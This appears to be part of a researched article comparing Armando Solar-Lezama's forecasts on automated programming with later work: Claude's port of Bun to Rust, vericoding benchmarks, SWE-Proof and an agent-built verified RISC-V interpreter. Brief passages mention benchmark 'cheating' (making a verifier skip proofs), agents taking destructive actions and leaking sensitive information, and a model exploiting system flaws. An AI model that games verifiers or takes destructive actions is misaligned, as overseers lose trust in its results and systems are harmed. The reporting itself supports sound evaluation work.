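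Another approach is to prove only properties that are easy to state and hard to dispute. This reduces the risk of proving the wrong thing, but it leaves most of the program's behavior to other checks. Some useful properties are specific to the business. A bank might want proof that transfers between its accounts never change the total amount of money, and someone who understands banking has to think of that property.

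People can also test the specification itself. Each test pairs an input with an output and checks whether the specification accepts the output if it is correct and rejects it if it has been altered. For the common-elements function, trying an empty result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] would have exposed the mistake. Lahiri reports that automated checks of this kind found five faulty specifications or labels that human reviewers had missed. These tests, like tests of programs, cover only some cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding more, and more varied, tests lowered the models' scores.

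Someone also has to decide which outputs are right, and Lahiri argues that only the user can. Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder, which generates several programs, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and prompts the user to say whether a particular output is correct. For example, the user might have to say whether the elements shared by [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. In a study of 15 professional developers working on small benchmark problems, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged from 40% to 84%.

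That method suits one person who wants one small function. The large applications Solar-Lezama described have many users with different needs, so one user's answer does not settle the question for the others.

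## What he expected of automated programming, and what has happened

In his interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances, probably from the first half of 2023, Solar-Lezama said that AI and older synthesis tools could already do "a really, really good job" on small programs, such as a script that moves files or rearranges data. For a whole application, someone has to break the problem into pieces with clear interfaces, make the pieces fit together and avoid repetition. He thought nobody was close to automating that work.

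His clearest forecast was about scale. A modern application can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and sometimes tens of millions. Existing tools "just don't operate at that scale", he said, and he saw nothing "in the pipeline" to suggest that they soon would. He thought machines might "someday" be able to find out what users need, but he did not expect anyone to ask for PowerPoint and get the finished application for "a very, very long time, if ever".

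In his November 2024 remark to the New York Times, which MIT News also quotes, he said that models then could not reason about code or trace a bug across a large system. By July 2025 he said that there had been great progress but that there was still a long way to go. He told MIT that he expected research to keep "taking bites out of each one of these challenges separately", and the results to reach commercial tools gradually. Those challenges include moving millions of lines of old business code from COBOL to Java, and finding the relevant parts of a large code base, where he said standard search methods are "very easily fooled" by code that does the same thing but looks different.

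In the April 2026 podcast he put less weight on size and more on how easily someone can check the result. Woods (2026), in *Why You Can’t Just Swap Humans for AI*, quotes him as having "pretty high confidence" that easily checked work will be completely automated within a few years, if it isn't already. But he added that "that is not most tasks". One of his exceptions is software design, where a team may not learn that it chose the wrong structure until a year later, when a simple new feature turns out to require a complete rewrite.

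### The Bun port

Early in May 2026, about two weeks after the podcast came out, Jarred Sumner began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate Bun from Zig into Rust. Bun is a large set of tools for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner had written the first version himself in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand. Memory management mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

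Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that he ported 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 11 days, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. At Anthropic's public prices the work would have cost about $165,000, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model it had not yet released.

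Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others reviewed the translation, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Within minutes, copies working in the same folder began to interfere with one another's files, and Sumner had to change their instructions.

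None of the new code worked at first. Claude fixed the compiler errors, then worked through Bun's existing tests, which are in TypeScript and so could run on either version of Bun. The Linux tests numbered 60,624 and contained about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner accepted the new version only when every test passed on all six platforms. No one had deleted or skipped any tests, and he confirmed that they were really running.

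The Rust compiler's memory rules also provided a form of property verification, though the guarantee holds only if the sections marked "unsafe", about 4% of the new code, are correct. After accepting the port, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing of the parts of Bun that read files and other structured text. The fuzzer ran those parts 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. No one proved that the new Bun behaves like the old one.

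By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line both did some work and checked the result. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the version that users receive, so the work stopped happening. In another case, Claude had left a temporary number in place, which cut how many file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

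The new version went into wide use despite these faults. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since a release on 17 June, and "barely anyone noticed", according to a passage on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026).

### Which forecasts the port overtook

The port exceeded Solar-Lezama's forecast about scale roughly three years after he made it. An AI system had produced a working program of several hundred thousand lines, and people were using it.

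Models still make mistakes when they reason about code, but his 2024 assessment that they don't know how to do it, or how to find bugs in large systems, is also out of date. To make the new Bun pass its tests, Claude had to trace faults through a very large program. In one case, a copy of Claude reviewing the code noticed that it would free memory while an outside library was still using it, even though the code had compiled and looked plausible.

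The July 2025 remarks are too general to count as clearly right or wrong. Migration was one of the challenges he had in mind, and the port was substantial progress on it. But that progress came more from a stronger general-purpose model, with many copies working together, than from separate research results on separate problems.

The port provides much less evidence about his view that people must work out what a large application should do. The old Bun already defined nearly all of the new one's behavior, much as a reference implementation does in Sketch. Sumner kept the same architecture and features and asked for a translation that changed as little as possible. He himself decided to leave Zig, to choose Rust over C++ and to convert everything at once. A team designing a new word processor would have no earlier version to copy and no existing set of a million checks to run.

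His 2026 distinction, based on ease of checking, fits the port better than his 2023 one, based on size. The task should have been out of reach because of its size, but it was a good candidate for automation because Claude could use the tests to find out within hours whether a change had broken something. A bank with old COBOL code and few tests would find the same kind of translation much harder to trust.

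### Who gains from AI tools, and the warning about agents

According to MIT CSAIL Alliances' description of the podcast, developers with the strongest foundations benefit most from AI tools. Solar-Lezama's reason, which Woods quotes in her article on teaching, is that anyone who wants to be "a partner to the model", and not just an observer hoping it gets things right, has to understand what the model understands. He also compared a manager who cannot program to someone who asks for a memo in English but can't proofread English.

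Sumner's experience is consistent with this. He knew Bun thoroughly, had once ported a similar program by hand, and could see when the process was going wrong. But the port has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much a less experienced programmer would have gained. He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and adjusting their instructions, work that may become easier as models improve.

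Solar-Lezama worries that companies will act on exaggerated accounts of what agents can do. In the conversation Woods reports, he said they might fire all their programmers "even before the technology can actually do that". He also said organizations have built their checks around human weaknesses such as fatigue and forgetfulness. An AI system in the same job would be much better than a person at many things but would fail in ways those checks were not designed to catch.

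According to the podcast description from MIT CSAIL Alliances, he thinks organizations shouldn't risk using agents in high-stakes settings yet. Developers have blocked the simple attacks on agents, but major vulnerabilities remain.

Later evidence gives little reason to drop the warning. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT master's thesis from May, notes that agents have taken destructive actions on computer systems and accidentally published sensitive information. Yao also notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. These examples concern agents' own mistakes and their use as attackers, not how well they resist attack. The Bun port doesn't count against the warning either, because the agents worked on a separate copy of the code, where a mistake could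 do little harm, and a person decided when to adopt it.

### Vericoding

A test suite with more than a million checks missed 19 faults in Bun. Vericoding offers a stronger guarantee because the language model has to write a proof along with the code. If Solar-Lezama is right that models improve fastest where checking is quick, they should get good at vericoding, since a verifier can accept or reject a proof without human judgment.

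For *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In both, an automatic solver does much of the proving, though the programmer often has to supply intermediate steps. In Lean, the model has to construct more of the proof itself.

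For each task the model received a formal specification, the definitions it relied on, and gaps for the code and proof, but no description in English. The model filled the gaps, the verifier checked the result, and any error messages went back to the model. Most tasks allowed five attempts. An answer counted as a success if the verifier accepted it and a separate check found no cheating, such as a command that makes the verifier skip a proof.

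| System | Specifications collected | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 27% |

The paper's summary gives the figures of 82%, 44% and 27%, but no single model did that well. The researchers dropped tasks that failed quality checks and left 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications out of the Lean percentages.

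Some successes were easier than they look. Bursuc and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for specifications that sometimes just repeat an implementation, and say specifications usually reveal at least the general idea of a solution. They tried to limit this in Dafny and Verus by marking some definitions as usable only in proofs. They inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. A model could satisfy such a specification without producing the program the original task called for.

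The tasks were also small. Most needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. In a test on one group of tasks, adding an English description did not help. The models generally wrote the code easily but had more difficulty proving it correct.

Models have improved quickly at writing proofs. An older test used 782 Dafny programs whose code was already written, so the model only had to help the verifier prove it correct. The best result on this test rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

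Yao later tested newer models on 423 specifications from the Lean part of the benchmark. Under the original procedure, leading American models without extended reasoning did about as well as their predecessors. Yao then let the models search Lean's mathematical library and work on each problem for up to 50 calls, and GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%. This result is not directly comparable with the 27% in the table, because the tasks were a subset and the model had many more chances. Still, it leaves little room for improvement on this set, and Yao concludes that researchers need harder problems taken from modern code.

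### Proofs for larger software

Shan Lu, of Microsoft and the University of Chicago, leads a group that has moved from small exercises to real systems. *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, wal.sh's notes on her 2026 talk, describes a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from Rust projects verified with Verus. Two operating-system kernels supply 361 of the tasks, and the rest come from software such as a memory allocator, a key-value store and systems that run across several computers.

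People had already written the specifications, and the model had to supply only the proofs. According to the notes, expensive models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do this and cheaper ones such as o4-mini could not, but the notes include no success rates. The result, according to the same notes, would not establish correctness from start to finish if an agent wrote the specification and nobody checked it.

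In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent more of the work. They asked it to write a RISC-V interpreter, a program that imitates a simple processor with 47 instructions. The agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean. It planned the program, wrote the specifications, code and proofs, and repaired the proofs that Rocq rejected. A separate tool then converted the verified code to C++.

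The agent finished within 30 minutes, and no one intervened after it started. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them specifications and proofs. The Rocq code became 2,848 lines of C++, and another 88 lines of unverified C++ handled input and output.

One instruction jumps to another place in the program and saves the address to return to. The agent's specification required the destination and return address to be correct, and memory and all other registers (the small stores where a processor keeps the values it is using) to stay unchanged. Without that last condition, an instruction that jumped correctly but corrupted an unrelated register could still have been proved correct.

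The finished interpreter passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours of fuzzing without a crash. But a language model wrote the tests, and fuzzing for crashes does not show that the interpreter's results are correct. The guarantee also depends on the conversion to C++ and on specifications that no person reviewed during the run. The agent's job was easier because the RISC-V manual specifies precisely what each instruction should do, and few business applications have such a document.

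Fang and Xiong believe this is the largest working program with a verified core that an agent has built entirely by itself. It is still less than 1% of the size of Bun. A second attempt, using Dafny, ran out of time. Rocq showed the agent what remained to be proved after each failure, while Dafny's solver often timed out without a useful explanation. Each was run only once, so the comparison is weak evidence that Rocq is the better choice.

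In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) applied formal proof to everyday maintenance. They wrote formal specifications for the repairs of 500 problems that users had reported in real Python projects. In one report, a user complained that a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification for that repair requires the plot's boundary to contain every point and each side to touch at least one point. To keep the proofs manageable, the researchers modeled only the code that changed and stated assumptions about the rest. A typical repair involved two functions and 14 lines.

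Claude Opus 4.8, working without a specification, passed the projects' hidden tests on 85.0% of the problems. The researchers then had other models search for inputs on which its repair and the developers' repair behaved differently. Its repair passed the tests and showed no difference on only 58.2% of the problems, so the search found a difference in nearly a third of the repairs that had passed. Some of these differences may be harmless, but the result shows that a test suite can miss many differences in behavior.

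When Claude also received a correct formal specification, it passed the tests on an average of 95.1% of the problems. Part of the improvement came from learning which functions to change, but the success rate was still 6.9 percentage points higher with the specification than with that information alone. When Claude had to write its own specification, its success rate stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%, no better than without one. In a separate test, auditing models accepted only 56% of the specifications Claude wrote. Most of the rejected ones covered too little of the behavior the repair had to change.

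Solar-Lezama does not mention vericoding or any of these projects in the passages Woods quotes from his podcast, and SWE-Proof came out months later. The findings are still relevant to what he said in 2023 about deciding what software should do. Given a correct specification, Claude could usually write the repair and prove it correct, but it often failed to state everything the repair had to do, even for changes of about 14 lines. The developers had already decided what the software should do in these cases. A model designing a new application would also have to help its users decide that.
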